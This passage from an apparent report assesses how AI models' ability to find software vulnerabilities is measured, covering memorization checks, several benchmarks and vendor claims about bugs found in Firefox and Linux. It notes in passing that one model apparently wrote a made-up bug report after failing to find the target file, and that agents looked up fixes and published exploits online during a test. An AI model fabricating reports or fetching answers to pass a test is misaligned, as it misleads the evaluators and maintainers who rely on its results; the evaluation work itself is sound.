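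*RUSTMIZAN* uses software tools to reformat code, rewrite loops, and rename variables and functions throughout a program. The tools reject any change that stops the program from compiling, and they track the vulnerable lines as these move. The researchers publish only the original programs and the tools, so each tester can create new versions that are less likely to be in training data.

They tested four leading models on the original and changed code. The score is F1 out of 100 for naming the exact vulnerable lines.

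| Model | Original code | Changed code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.2 | 19.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5 | 16.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.1 | 20.7 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 20.2 | 25.2 |

The average fell by only half a point, and the researchers report no clear sign of contamination. Because that average combines three small drops with one larger rise, individual models could still have memorized some of the material. Still, the drops were much smaller than the 24% to 49% found in earlier studies of related coding tasks.

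*CheckerBench* reports a similar result for a different task, writing programs that detect known types of flaw. The researchers paraphrased 100 tasks and then replaced the names in them. Afterward, Claude Opus 4.8 named 1% of the CVEs, down from 10%, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro named 1%, down from 8%. But their success rates on the tasks fell by only 3 and 2 points, respectively. Although the models evidently recognized some of the vulnerabilities, this helped them little.

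A drop in score doesn't always mean that a model was relying on memory. Names like `caption` and `length` make code easier to understand than `out` and `n` do, so losing them can also lower the score. Making the same changes to bugs from after the cutoff can help separate the two effects. If the score falls just as much on those bugs, the less informative names probably caused the drop.

The changes also have to be neutral. When *RUSTMIZAN* added misleading comments and names that made dangerous code look safe, Claude Sonnet 4.6's score fell from 23.2 to 12.8. This drop shows how easily a model can be misled, but it is not evidence of memorization.

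### Deliberately training on the test

If a score doesn't fall when the code changes, either the model wasn't relying on memory or the changes weren't enough to disrupt its recall. Researchers can find out whether a check detects memorization by training a model on the test and then running the check on that model.

The *RUSTMIZAN* team did this with three small open models, repeating the original test items and their answers ten times in training. The results for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, again as F1 out of 100, were:

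| What the model had to name | Before this training | After it, original code | After it, changed code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable lines | 6.3 | 78.7 | 7.5 |
| Vulnerable functions | 3.5 | 82.1 | 61.4 |
| CWE type | 2.5 | 89.5 | 84.6 |

Changing the code cut the inflated score for finding vulnerable lines by 71 points, almost to its original level. So the check works well for tests that require exact lines, but badly for tests that require only the type of weakness, because the model still recognized the programs well enough to give the memorized label.

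Ten repetitions of a small test also give a model much more exposure than most accidental leaks would. The experiment shows that renaming can reveal strong memorization, but renaming might miss weaker memorization. The experiment also can't show whether some other model has seen the test.

Zibaeirad and Vieira (2026), in *Calibration Without Comprehension*, studied a weaker kind of leak. They built a test from 417 CVEs in Linux, each with a vulnerable and a repaired version of the code. They trained three models on each of five public collections of vulnerable code, producing 15 security-trained models. Almost 60% of the test's older CVEs appeared in at least one of these collections.

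The models did not improve more on CVEs from their training data than on others, which suggests that this overlap did not help them. One version of Qwen3-4B gained 33.2 points on CVEs in its training data and 36.0 on the rest. The DeepSeek model got worse on both.

A test sample can share a CVE number with the training data without its answer having leaked, mainly because a fix to Linux often changes several functions, only one of which contains the bug. The training collections attach the same CVE to all of them and label most as safe, with about 51 safe examples for every vulnerable one. For eight CVEs that Zibaeirad and Vieira checked in one collection, the vulnerable function wasn't in the training portion. About 30% of the overlapping samples also had a CWE label that they considered wrong.

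They estimate that 84% of the 281 overlapping samples gave the model no usable memory of the answer, but this figure doesn't follow from their counts. They list 88 samples with a wrong label and 49 from the collection with the missing functions, which is at most 137 in total, or 49%. The real share could be higher, because they also found mismatched functions in another collection but don't say how many.

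The test was also poorly suited to detecting an advantage from remembering known vulnerabilities, because the best model was right 52.1% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Some models gave nearly the same answer to everything. GPT-4.1-mini almost always called the code safe, while the smaller DeepSeek model almost always called it vulnerable. Zibaeirad and Vieira warn that contamination can still matter elsewhere.

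Their result is compatible with *RUSTMIZAN*'s. Training on the exact test items and answers raised scores greatly, while training on loosely related material with the same CVE numbers did not. A developer who reports that 60% of a test's CVEs were in the training data has shown a risk of an inflated score, but not that the score is inflated.

Developers who train on vulnerable code should also test on whole projects that they kept out of training. Otherwise, some test functions may be nearly identical to training functions from the same project. Szolnoki and Antal trained UniXcoder, a small code model, and got an F1 of 0.446 when they split the functions randomly between training and test. When no project appeared in both, the score fell to 0.298. Some of the higher score probably came from familiarity with the projects, even though the test items were new.

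### Planting marker strings

Benchmark designers can also prepare for leaks by putting a long random string, often called a canary, in every file of the test. The string appears nowhere else, so a model that can complete it has almost certainly trained on one of those files or a copy. Model developers can also search their training data for the string and remove any file that contains it. Happe and Cito recommend putting canaries in a benchmark's documentation too.

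A model that can't complete the canary string may still have seen the test. Someone may have copied the questions to another website without the canary, or the model may have learned the answers but not a meaningless string. The canary also marks only the test item, not the CVE record or the fix, which were public before the benchmark existed.

Happe and Cito also suggest changing details such as usernames, passwords and file paths each time the test runs, so that a memorized solution no longer works. Similarly, one task in the kernel exploit benchmark mentioned earlier requires the model to read eight bytes from a memory address that changes with every run. But a published exploit could still help the model find the vulnerable code, and finding that code is the most important part of a discovery test.

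## Tests that make a model examine code

Quizzes leave out the search for a bug, and a remembered fix can replace it. Tests on real code can also remove much of the search by telling the model where the bug is or what it looks like. The amount of help varies a lot, as the example of Lantern, the invented image viewer, shows:

| What the model receives | What it would be for Lantern | What success supports |
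|---|---|---|
| One function to label safe or vulnerable | `show_caption` on its own | The model recognizes this kind of bug when someone points to the right few lines |
| The codebase and a description of the bug | All of Lantern, plus "copies an image caption without checking its length" | The model can reach and trigger a known bug |
| The codebase and a partial hint | All of Lantern, plus the name of the caption file and the words "buffer overflow" | The model can find a mistake within a small area |
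| The codebase alone | All of Lantern | The model can find bugs |

A benchmark's name is a poor guide to which row it belongs in. The prompt is a much better one.

### One function at a time

In the simplest tests, the model reads a single function and judges whether it is vulnerable. Designers can build thousands of such questions from past security fixes, and a program can mark the answers. But often about half the functions in these tests are vulnerable, a larger share than in real software.

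Suppose a codebase has 10,000 functions, 10 of them vulnerable, and a detector correctly classifies 90% of the vulnerable functions and 90% of the safe ones. It finds 9 of the 10 bugs, but it also flags 999 of the 9,990 safe functions. Only 9 of its 1,008 reports, or 0.9%, are real bugs. If a maintainer needs 15 minutes to check each report, checking them all takes 252 hours, or 28 hours for each real bug found.

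On a test with 100 vulnerable functions and 100 safe ones, the same detector would make 90 correct reports and 10 false ones, so 90% of its reports would be real. The detector is no worse in the second case. The bugs are just much rarer. If *d* is the detection rate, *f* is the share of safe functions that the detector flags (its false-positive rate) and *b* is the share of functions that are vulnerable, then:

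share of reports that are real = *d* × *b* / (*d* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

For half the reports in the large codebase to be real, the detector could raise only 9 false alarms, a false-positive rate of 0.09%. A test with 100 safe functions can't measure a rate that low, because even a detector with ten times that rate would often flag none of them.

### Leading models on 150 functions

In *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?*, Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues (2026) gave six general models and one security-trained model 150 functions in C, Java and Python. The functions, 78 vulnerable and 72 safe, came from VulnLLM-R, a public test set. To get credit for a vulnerable function, a model had to flag it as vulnerable and name the right CWE type.

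The last column below applies each model's false-positive rate to the 9,990 safe functions in the example above.

| Model | Detection rate | False-positive rate | False alarms in the large codebase |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperIntel Defense-LLM | 84.6% | 9.7% | about 970 |
| Codex 5.3 | 82.1% | 15.3% | about 1,500 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.7% | 27.8% | about 2,800 |
| GPT-5.4 | 74.4% | 33.3% | about 3,300 |
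| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.0% | 36.1% | about 3,600 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3% | 43.1% | about 4,300 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.7% | 45.8% | about 4,600 |

Even the best model would raise nearly a thousand false alarms while finding 8 or 9 real bugs, although 90% of its reports in the test were correct. It could raise fewer false alarms in practice if the safe functions in the test look more suspicious than ordinary code does.

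The general models did especially badly on C. Four of the six found at least 95% of the vulnerable C functions, but no more than 58% of their reports on C code were correct. Dahiya and colleagues blame common C practices, such as managing memory by hand, that look dangerous even when they are safe. A model like this would flag both of Lantern's `memcpy` calls, even though a check in another file protects one of them.

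The researchers work for SuperIntel, which built the winning model, and they argue that security needs specialized models. Their evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. SuperIntel's model raised 7 false alarms and Codex 5.3 raised 11, a gap of about 6 percentage points with a margin of error of about 11. The model's advantage over Sonnet is too large to be chance, but SuperIntel trained it to answer "safe" when uncertain, which reduces false alarms but makes it miss more bugs. GPT-5.4 ran without extended reasoning. The comparison also leaves out the 80-billion-parameter open model that SuperIntel started from, so the gain from security training is unknown.

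### Right verdicts with wrong reasons

A model can correctly label a function vulnerable without finding the actual bug. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (Hu, Ahir and colleagues, 2026) describes a function that removes an entry from a cache, frees the entry's memory, and then writes the entry's name to a log, which is a use-after-free bug. A model correctly called the function vulnerable and named the right type of bug, but it identified the wrong line as the cause. A misleading comment had led it to assume that a helper function freed the memory earlier. A maintainer who trusted this explanation could change the helper and leave the real bug in place.

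Hu and colleagues had two experts read four models' explanations for 64 pairs of functions, each made up of a vulnerable function and its repaired version. The models' verdicts were right 46% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models called both versions vulnerable in 33% to 58% of the pairs, so many of their correct reports did not depend on the bug being there.

The researchers report that about 60% of correct verdicts came with invented or uncheckable claims. That share probably varied a lot between models. Uncheckable claims appeared in 19% to 34% of responses, depending on the model, but only Claude Sonnet 5 often cited outside facts such as CVE records. It did so in 44% of its responses, and 61% of those claims were wrong.

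To check reasoning on a larger scale, the team built VERA. It makes a model fill in a form that lists each pointer, each operation on it and each change of state, such as from "allocated" to "freed". Eight checks, most of them ordinary programs, then compare the form with the code and look for contradictions. Errors were about as common when the model's verdict was right as when it was wrong. For example, the conclusion failed the consistency check in 64% of cases with right verdicts and 59% of cases with wrong ones. Some errors may come from the model's trouble with the form rather than the code, but that should affect both groups alike.

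The results also show a weakness of testing functions in isolation. For CWE-772, in which a program fails to release a resource such as an open file, the models flagged 75% of the vulnerable functions and 73% of the safe ones. The code that releases the resource may be elsewhere in the program, outside the function the models were given.

A function test that includes repaired versions is therefore much more useful than one that doesn't, especially if the model must explain each verdict. A good result is evidence that the model could review code someone else has picked out, but little evidence that it would have picked out that code itself.

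### Whole programs built to be vulnerable

In *RealVuln*, Pellew and Raza (2026) tested 15 scanners on complete programs instead of single functions. They used 26 small Python web applications that people had written with deliberate flaws for teaching or hacking contests. The answer key lists 676 vulnerabilities and 120 traps, which are pieces of safe code that look dangerous. In one trap, a login function passes a visitor's input to a database library. This looks like SQL injection, in which an attacker inserts commands into a database query, but the library handles the input safely.

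A report counts as correct if it names the right file, an accepted CWE type and a line within ten lines of the marked code. These are some of the results:

| Scanner | Kind | Detection rate | Share of reports that were real | F1 | F3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kolega.Dev | Specialized | 80.9% | 38.8% | 52.4 | 73.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | General model | 49.8% | 78.5% | 60.9 | 51.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | General model | 49.1% | 77.4% | 60.1 | 51.0 |
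| Grok 4.20 Reasoning | General model | 26.3% | 92.7% | 41.0 | 28.4 |
| Semgrep | Fixed rules | 17.5% | 20.5% | 18.9 | 17.7 |
| SecLab Taskflow Agent | Specialized | 7.7% | 60.5% | 13.7 | 8.4 |

F3 resembles F1 but gives the detection rate nine times as much weight as the share of reports that were real bugs. Pellew and Raza chose it as their main score because a missed bug can do far more harm than a false alarm. They also develop Kolega.Dev, which ranks first on F3 but sixth on F1. They disclose this interest and have published the answer key, every scanner's output and the scoring code, so others can recalculate the ranking.

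Their figures imply that Kolega.Dev found about 550 of the bugs and made about 860 false reports, while Sonnet found about 340 and made about 90. Kolega.Dev found about 210 more bugs than Sonnet but made about 770 more false reports. A bank with a large security team might accept that, but two volunteers who maintain a software library probably wouldn't.

Pellew and Raza's own table contradicts their claim that specialized scanners beat general models, and general models beat fixed rules, whatever the weighting. Five general models beat Kolega.Dev, a specialized scanner, on F1. The other specialized scanner, GitHub's SecLab agent, scored lower than the rule-based Semgrep on both measures. The SecLab agent runs on GPT-5.4 but examines only three to five kinds of threat per program, so it misses most of the bugs by design. Buyers therefore can't infer much about a scanner's performance just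 from its being specialized.

RealVuln gives no hints, so it is formally a discovery test. But its 26 programs total only about 20,000 lines, with one bug for every 30 lines. Bugs are so dense that a scanner hardly needs to narrow its search, and the base-rate problem almost disappears. Pellew and Raza also think the models have probably been trained on some of these programs, which are public. They argue that the traps limit the benefit of memorization, but a model that had memorized where the real bugs are could avoid the traps too.

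### A codebase and a description of the bug

A proof of concept avoids much of the dispute over false alarms because a grader can run it and see whether the program crashes. The *CyberGym* benchmark requires a model to produce one for each of 1,507 bugs. The bugs come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that feeds open-source programs huge numbers of random inputs until one causes a crash. Each bug comes with an input that triggers it and a fix from the program's developers.

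GPT-4.1 turned the message attached to each fix into a description, typically about 24 words long. An agent receives this description and the code from just before the fix, and must produce an input that triggers the bug. The grader runs the input on both versions of the program. To succeed, the input must crash the old version but not the fixed one.

The second condition checks that the right bug caused the crash. If Lantern's version 2.4 fixes the caption bug, a picture with a 200-byte caption will crash version 2.3 but not 2.4. A picture that crashes both must be triggering something else, such as a bug in how Lantern reads copyright notices.

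The team's published example, from the image editor GraphicsMagick, shows how much the description helps. The description names the vulnerable function and explains that it doesn't check whether one part of a file is at least 5 bytes long. The agent searched the code for the function's name, read the relevant lines and looked at a sample file of the right type. Its first test file didn't crash the program, but its second, one byte longer, did. This took some skill, but the agent didn't have to identify the vulnerable function or work out what was wrong with it.

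That makes it a test of reproduction, not discovery. An experiment with GPT-4.1 shows the effect of each extra piece of information:

| What the agent received | Success rate |
|---|---|
| The code alone | 3.5% |
| Also the description | 9.4% |
| Also a trace of the crash | 13.1% |
| Also the fix and the repaired code | 17.1% |

The description nearly tripled the success rate. But the agent still failed 83% of the time when it could see the fix, so making a working input was evidently a large obstacle. GPT-4.1 reproduced 43.5% of the bugs whose known crashing input was shorter than 10 bytes, but only about 6% or fewer of those whose input was longer than 100 bytes. Even an agent given only the code may therefore score low partly because it could not trigger bugs that it had noticed.

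### From 20% to saturation

In the original tests, Claude Sonnet 4 had the best score on the full benchmark, 17.9%. With extended reasoning, GPT-5 reached 22.0% on a sample of 300 bugs, up from 7.7% with minimal reasoning. Three models trained to repair ordinary software bugs scored 2.0% or less, although they did well on SWE-bench, the test they were trained for. Specialized training can raise a model's score on one coding test without helping much on a closely related task, as it can with quizzes.

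By June 2026, Epoch AI judged CyberGym essentially saturated. Claude Opus 4.6 had reached 74%, and Mythos Preview was close to the highest score possible. Epoch AI found that about 5% of the bug descriptions are too vague to identify the bug, which limits even a perfect agent to about 95%. It suspected the practical limit is lower, because the prompt doesn't make clear that only the described bug counts. According to Anthropic, leading models can crash the old program more than 95% of the time if any crash counts.

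A high CyberGym score is still good evidence that a model can work through a large codebase and confirm a bug in it. A maintainer could use such a model to check which vague bug reports are real. But CyberGym can no longer distinguish between the leading models, and it covers only memory errors in C and C++ that random testing had already exposed. Grading based on crashes can't detect a faulty permission check on a website, because the fault doesn't cause a crash.

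### N-Day-Bench starts near the bug

In *N-Day-Bench* (mufeedvh, 2026), the model "starts from sink hints". A sink is the place where untrusted data does its damage, such as the `memcpy` call in Lantern. A model that starts there must still trace the caption's length back to the file and check that nothing limits it, but someone else has done most of the search. The benchmark therefore tests discovery less than its subtitle, "Can LLMs find real vulnerabilities in real codebases?", suggests.

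The benchmark, from the company winfunc, takes new cases each month from GitHub's security advisories, so that the bugs can be more recent than the models' training data. In April 2026, it accepted 47 of the 1,000 advisories it scanned. One language model reads each advisory and writes the answer key. The model being tested gets 24 commands to explore the last version of the code before the fix. A third model then grades its report without knowing which model wrote it.

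In the April results (AI Beat, 2026), GPT-5.4 came first with a score of 83.93, followed by GLM-5.1 (80.13), Claude Opus 4.6 (79.95) and Kimi K2.5 (77.18). Gemini 3.1 Pro came last with 68.50.

The scores are grades out of 100 rather than detection rates. The rubric gives 30% of the weight to identifying the right bug, 30% to tracing the data correctly, and the remaining 40% to impact, evidence and avoiding exaggeration. The grading model assigns the total directly, and no program checks that it agrees with the scores for each part.

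Readers on Hacker News, a discussion site, examined the public transcripts and found serious errors. In one case, neither GPT-5.4 nor Claude Opus 4.6 could find the file named in the prompt. GPT-5.4 gave up and was graded "missed". Claude used up its allowed commands and wrote a report anyway, which the grading model rated "excellent". The reader who found this thought Claude had probably made the report up from similar code or bugs in its training data. In another case, GLM-5.1 got 93 points after wrongly reporting that a program didn't reject a certain kind of file link, even though it quoted the lines that reject it.

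With only 47 cases, a single undeserved score of 93 raises a model's average by 2 points. Two such errors would explain GPT-5.4's lead over GLM-5.1. VERA's results suggest that language models often make this kind of error when grading. When Hu and colleagues had a language model check free-form explanations for errors, it found none in 87% of the cases where VERA's stricter checks found one in the structured answer from the model that wrote the explanation.

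N-Day-Bench's April run also included no safe code, so a model lost little by always reporting a bug. mufeedvh acknowledged that models have high false-positive rates and promised to measure them from the next run. The April scores are therefore best read as a rough measure of how well models explain a bug once they know where the damage occurs.

### SEC-bench Pro names the file and the type of bug

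Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SEC-bench Pro*, criticize CyberGym because its descriptions can name the vulnerable function. Their own benchmark reveals less, though its prompt still names the source files to examine, the type of vulnerability and the kind of error a successful input should produce. It withholds the exact location, the cause and the known proof of concept.

The 344 bugs come from much harder targets than Lantern. Of these, 103 are in V8 and 104 in SpiderMonkey, the parts of Chrome and Firefox that run a website's code, and 137 are in the Linux kernel. The team started from security reports that included a proof of concept and a fix, rebuilt the old software, and kept only the bugs it could reproduce. Each agent had 90 minutes per bug and was not allowed to use random testing.

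| Model | V8 | SpiderMonkey | Linux | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 47.6% | 44.2% | 77.4% | 58.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.0% | 25.0% | 52.6% | 39.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 22.3% | 27.9% | 39.4% | 30.8% |
| GLM-5 | 1.9% | 5.8% | 3.6% | 3.8% |

Opus 4.6 ran out of time on 208 of the 344 bugs and solved most of those it finished, so its low score partly reflects the time limit. The team used this version because its service for accessing Claude blocked newer ones from this kind of work.

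The grading is more careful than N-Day-Bench's. The harness runs each input on the vulnerable version, the fixed version and the latest version, and a language model then compares the crash reports with the target bug. Lee and colleagues checked the model's decisions by hand and found that it had accepted 451 of the 464 valid solutions and four invalid ones. A simpler rule, which required a crash before the fix and no errors after it, rejected 204 of the valid solutions, often because the fixed version still had a neighbouring bug. CyberGym's rule is slightly more lenient because it allows harmless errors after the fix, but it probably rejects some valid inputs for the same reason.

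Internet access was another problem. In early runs, GPT-5.5 solved 122 of the 137 Linux bugs, but the transcripts showed agents opening the fix or downloading the original proof of concept. After the team cut off internet access and tightened the grading, it solved 106. Lee and colleagues describe cutting off access only for the Linux runs of OpenAI's agent, so some browser scores may still include answers that an agent looked up.

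A high score on SEC-bench Pro is good evidence that a model can find a subtle mistake in complicated code when it is told which files to read and what kind of mistake to look for. That is close to the work of a specialist who reviews one component at a time. OpenAI has adopted the benchmark for its newer models, so buyers are likely to see these scores, but they don't measure the share of unknown bugs a model would find.

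### A codebase and no hint

CyberGym also searched for new bugs by giving GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 only the code of the latest versions of 431 open-source projects. GPT-4.1 caused 16 crashes, and GPT-5 caused 56. People then checked the crashes for causes and duplicates, which left 7 zero-days from GPT-4.1 and 22 from GPT-5. Both models found four of the same zero-days, so the total was 25.

This is direct evidence of discovery, because the bugs were unknown and no answers could have leaked. The number of bugs found also depends heavily on how many programs are tested. The 431 projects contain 1,748 programs to test, so even GPT-5 found a new bug in only about one program in eighty, and nobody knows how many it missed.

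The team argues that CyberGym must be a reliable guide to real-world ability because GPT-5 beat GPT-4.1 on the benchmark and in the search for real bugs. With only two models, the rankings would agree half the time by chance. The result is encouraging, but a comparison of ten models would be far more convincing.

BountyBench uses 40 bug bounties (payments that organisations made to people who reported flaws) from 25 real systems. In its Detect task, the designers vary how much information the agent gets, from none, which amounts to searching for a zero-day, to details of one specific vulnerability. Agents did better with more information, and the differences between them were also larger. The designers expected the version with little information to become more useful as agents improve. A Detect score therefore means little unless the developer also reports how much information the agent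 got.

*ZeroDayBench* (Lau, Sloot and colleagues, 2026) asks agents to find and patch 22 critical vulnerabilities in open-source code. It describes the bugs as novel, but Lee and colleagues list it among benchmarks based on real CVEs. Both descriptions could be right if the designers adapted known flaws to programs that didn't have them. In that case, a model couldn't remember the fix for that program, but it might recognize the kind of flaw.

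GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 could not reliably solve the tasks on their own, though newer models may do much better. Requiring a patch makes the test closer to a maintainer's needs, but a failure is harder to interpret because an agent may find the bug and then write a bad fix. "Zero-day" in the name describes the bugs and doesn't indicate how much the prompt tells the agent about them, so anyone quoting a score should check the prompt.

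### Real bugs outside the answer key

A model that searches freely may find a real bug that the test designers didn't know about. Suppose a codebase contains 10 bugs listed in the answer key and 5 that nobody has reported. A model makes 12 reports. Seven match the key, four describe unreported bugs and one is wrong. The scoring program counts the last five as false positives and calculates that 58% of the reports are real, when the true figure is 92%.

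In CyberGym, agents trying to reproduce known bugs made 759 inputs that crashed the supposedly fixed versions, and all of these counted as failures. The team tried them on the latest versions, where 35 still caused crashes, and traced those to nine zero-days that had been in the code for at least 969 days on average. Another 18 of the 759 inputs revealed incomplete fixes. The paper reports 34 zero-days in total, which are these nine and the 25 from the open search.

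SEC-bench Pro's runs also uncovered two new bugs in V8. Google paid $20,000 for one of them, but the benchmark gives no credit for an input that triggers anything other than the target bug.

RealVuln has the same problem in its count of false reports. At most 120 of Kolega.Dev's roughly 860 false reports could have come from the traps. The rest matched nothing in the answer key. Many of those are probably wrong or duplicates, but some could be real flaws that the labellers missed. The traps are more reliable evidence because somebody examined each one and judged it safe.

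This problem gets worse with larger codebases and better models. A strong model could score lower than a weak one because it reports more bugs that aren't in the answer key. The only real remedy is to have people check the unmatched reports, or at least a random sample of them, since checking them all is slow and expensive.

### Whether a hard discovery test exists

In June 2026, Epoch AI found no unsaturated benchmark for bug discovery, but it thought a private Anthropic test based on OSS-Fuzz might come closest. Models in this test look for bugs and then try to exploit them, and the lowest level of success is causing a crash. Claude Opus 4.8 caused a crash 61.5% of the time, Mythos Preview 76.7% and Mythos 5 80%. These scores leave some room for improvement, but outsiders can't inspect the test or run it on other models.

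A newer test is dfbench, from the security company depthfirst. According to depthfirst's *Introducing dfbench v1*, it measures open-ended defensive work on tasks that the company keeps private. The company objects that CyberGym's main task measures neither the discovery of zero-days nor the share of reports that are correct in an open-ended audit. Those are the right things to measure, but depthfirst has a commercial interest in the results. Keeping the tasks private protects against contamination but makes the scores harder to check.

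Among the public tests, SEC-bench Pro has the most realistic code. GPT-5.5 scored 58.4% on it, which left plenty of room for improvement, though GPT-5.5 is no longer a leading model. A tester could also easily remove the test's hints by deleting the file names, the bug type and the expected error from the prompt, then run the same 344 bugs again. Scores would probably fall a lot, and someone would have to examine every crash that didn't match the target, but comparing the new scores with the original ones would show how much the hints had helped.

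## Checking a claim that a model found new bugs

Developers can also use a model to look for bugs in real software, then report what it finds to the maintainers. Anthropic and OpenAI both did this in 2026, and each announced large numbers of new bugs. This evidence avoids two of the main weaknesses of benchmarks, leaked answers and hints, but it has others, mostly because developers announce successes rather than failures.

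### What a new bug rules out

Suppose a model reports the caption bug in Lantern, the invented image viewer, and the maintainers answer that the bug is real and new to them. Nobody has written a CVE record or a fix for it, so the model can't have memorized either. The maintainers know the code and usually have no stake in the model's reputation, so their answer is also good evidence that the report is correct.

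Memorization could still explain an occasional bug. Someone may have described the crash on a forum without realizing it was a security problem, or fixed the same mistake in another viewer that shares the code. But memorization is unlikely to explain dozens of bugs in a program as closely watched as a web browser.

A confirmed bug leaves other things open. Imagine that a developer announces that its model found 12 new bugs in Lantern, and that the full history looks like this:

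| Stage | Reports left |
|---|---|
| The model reports a vulnerability | 90 |
| A test picture crashes Lantern | 30 |
| The maintainers accept the report as a vulnerability | 20 |
| Nobody had reported the bug before | 12 |

The announcement is true, but 70 of the 90 reports led to no confirmed vulnerability. If the maintainers read all 90 at 15 minutes each, they spent 22.5 hours. If the harness first discarded the 60 reports without a working test picture, they spent 7.5 hours on the remaining 30. The developer's staff might have done that filtering by hand, in which case they deserve part of the credit.

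Cost also matters. If a search that found 12 new bugs cost $24,000, each bug cost $2,000. If an older model finds 11 of the 12 with the same code and budget, the new model is hardly an improvement, however impressive the bugs are.

### Eight checks, in order

1. Proof. Each report should come with an input or test that someone else can run on a stated version of the software.
2. Confirmation. The maintainers should have accepted the report as a vulnerability, preferably in a public advisory and not only in the developer's announcement.
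3. Novelty. Nobody should have published the bug before the model reported it. Old bug reports, mailing lists and fixes all count as publication, as well as CVE records. It also helps to know whether the model had internet access.
4. Severity. The maintainers' rating is better than the developer's, because the developer has a reason to exaggerate.
5. Fix. A released fix shows that the maintainers thought the bug worth their time. A missing fix is weak evidence against the claim, since volunteers may be slow.
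6. False positives. The developer should give the total number of reports, and explain who or what removed the wrong ones.
7. Budget. This includes model access, repeated runs and staff time, as well as how much code the search covered.
8. Comparison. Another model should have searched the same code with the same harness and budget.

Doing the checks in order saves effort, because a claim that fails an early check rarely needs the later ones. For example, if nobody can reproduce a crash, its severity isn't worth arguing about. The first five checks establish that the bugs are real, new and important. Someone choosing a model also needs the last three, which are more likely to be missing from announcements.

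### GPT-6 Cyber in Firefox

OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to selected customers on 5 November 2026. Its announcement, *GPT-6 Cyber*, describes a model trained to find and validate exploitable vulnerabilities. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026), it is a version of OpenAI's general model GPT-6 Astra tuned for security. It is therefore a security-trained model like Cisco's Foundation-Sec-8B, but it was built from a far stronger model.

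The best evidence that GPT-6 Cyber can find bugs comes from Firefox. OpenAI reported 81 previously unknown vulnerabilities in the browser, each with evidence and a test that reproduces the bug, and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated all 81 high severity. InternetUA's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Cyber* (2026) adds that OpenAI's team sent Mozilla fixes proposed by the model. Mozilla began applying fixes soon after it received the reports.

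The claim therefore does well on the first five checks. Mozilla's rating is especially useful because it is fairly strict. According to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*, Mozilla rates a bug as high if it can be triggered by normal behaviour, such as visiting a web page.

Most of these details come from OpenAI, so Mozilla's own publications are worth checking. Bot Mutiny relays a report by the news site Crypto Briefing that Mozilla credited OpenAI in its security advisory for Firefox 159. Mozilla's August 2026 advisory for Firefox 154 has examples of such credits. It lists an identifier, component, reporter and impact rating for each fixed vulnerability (Mozilla, 2026), and two of the high-impact entries name "Amy Burnett of OpenAI" as the reporter. Both are for bugs in which the browser uses memory it has already freed.

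An entry like this is good evidence that Mozilla accepted the bug. But it credits a person and her employer, so it doesn't show whether she used a model, or which one. To learn how much of the work GPT-6 Cyber did on its 81 bugs, a reader would need OpenAI's records of the search as well as Mozilla's advisory.

The 81 confirmed bugs also aren't enough to judge false positives without knowing how many reports OpenAI sent Mozilla. The model was a great help if it took 90 reports to get 81 confirmed bugs, but it created a lot of work if it took 2,000. We can't calculate a detection rate either, because nobody knows how many high-severity bugs Firefox contains.

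GPT-6 Cyber also showed that 30 known Firefox issues were more severe than Mozilla had thought. This is useful for deciding what to fix first, but it doesn't count as finding new bugs.

### GPT-6 Cyber in Linux

The Linux results in OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* involve far more bugs but are harder to interpret. The paper describes an automatic pipeline that, in one run, validated and wrote patches for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Each vulnerability could give an ordinary user full control of the computer.

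OpenNET's *948 уязвимостей в ядре Linux с подтверждёнными эксплоитами для получения прав root* (2026) describes a pipeline in which agents first picked out the 2.8 million lines of code that seemed most promising, about 7% of the total, and then searched them for possible vulnerabilities. To remove false positives, the pipeline wrote a trial exploit for each candidate and ran it on an isolated virtual machine. OpenNET counts 1,724 vulnerabilities in all. The pipeline developed exploits that gained full control for 948 of them and exploits that leaked information for another 291.

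Reports differ on what GPT-6 Cyber did. Bot Mutiny writes that the model reproduced 1,724 vulnerabilities. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026) relays an Axios report that the system "identified" them. This would count as discovery only if the model identified the vulnerabilities rather than reproducing them.

The pipeline clearly did search for bugs, but GPT-6 Cyber may not have done the searching. OpenNET names two older models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Cyber. Kovacs (2026), in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*, refers only to an unreleased OpenAI cyber model. Both accounts could be right if different models worked on different stages. If the older models found the candidate bugs and GPT-6 Cyber confirmed and exploited them, GPT-6 Cyber's achievement in Linux was reproducing and exploiting bugs rather than finding them.

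The Linux bugs are also less clearly new. Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* that people were already discussing a third of them in public. If that is a third of the 948, about 630 could be new. The pipeline may well have found the other 316 independently, but memorization or a web search could also explain them.

The evidence that the bugs are real is very strong because an exploit that takes control of a machine is better proof than a crash. The maintainers' confirmation therefore matters less here than for most bugs. InternetUA reports that OpenAI sent Linux developers 304 critical findings with suggested fixes, so the developers may have judged only part of the total so far.

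The exploits' severity depends on the machine. They worked on ordinary versions of Linux with the usual protections turned on. The pipeline also tried them in the more restricted environment that Google uses for its kernelCTF contest, where only 21 gained full control and 25 leaked information. That is still remarkable, since contestants had demonstrated 26 exploits for full control in all of 2026. But for someone who runs a similarly locked-down system, those 21 matter much more than the 948.

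OpenAI reported spending $1.2 million on model access for this search, or about $1,280 for each of the 948 exploits. OpenNET compares this with the $20,000 to $70,000 that hacking contests pay for one such exploit. The comparison makes the pipeline look somewhat cheaper than it was, because a contest prize has to cover all of a person's time, while the $1,280 leaves out the salaries of the people who built the pipeline.

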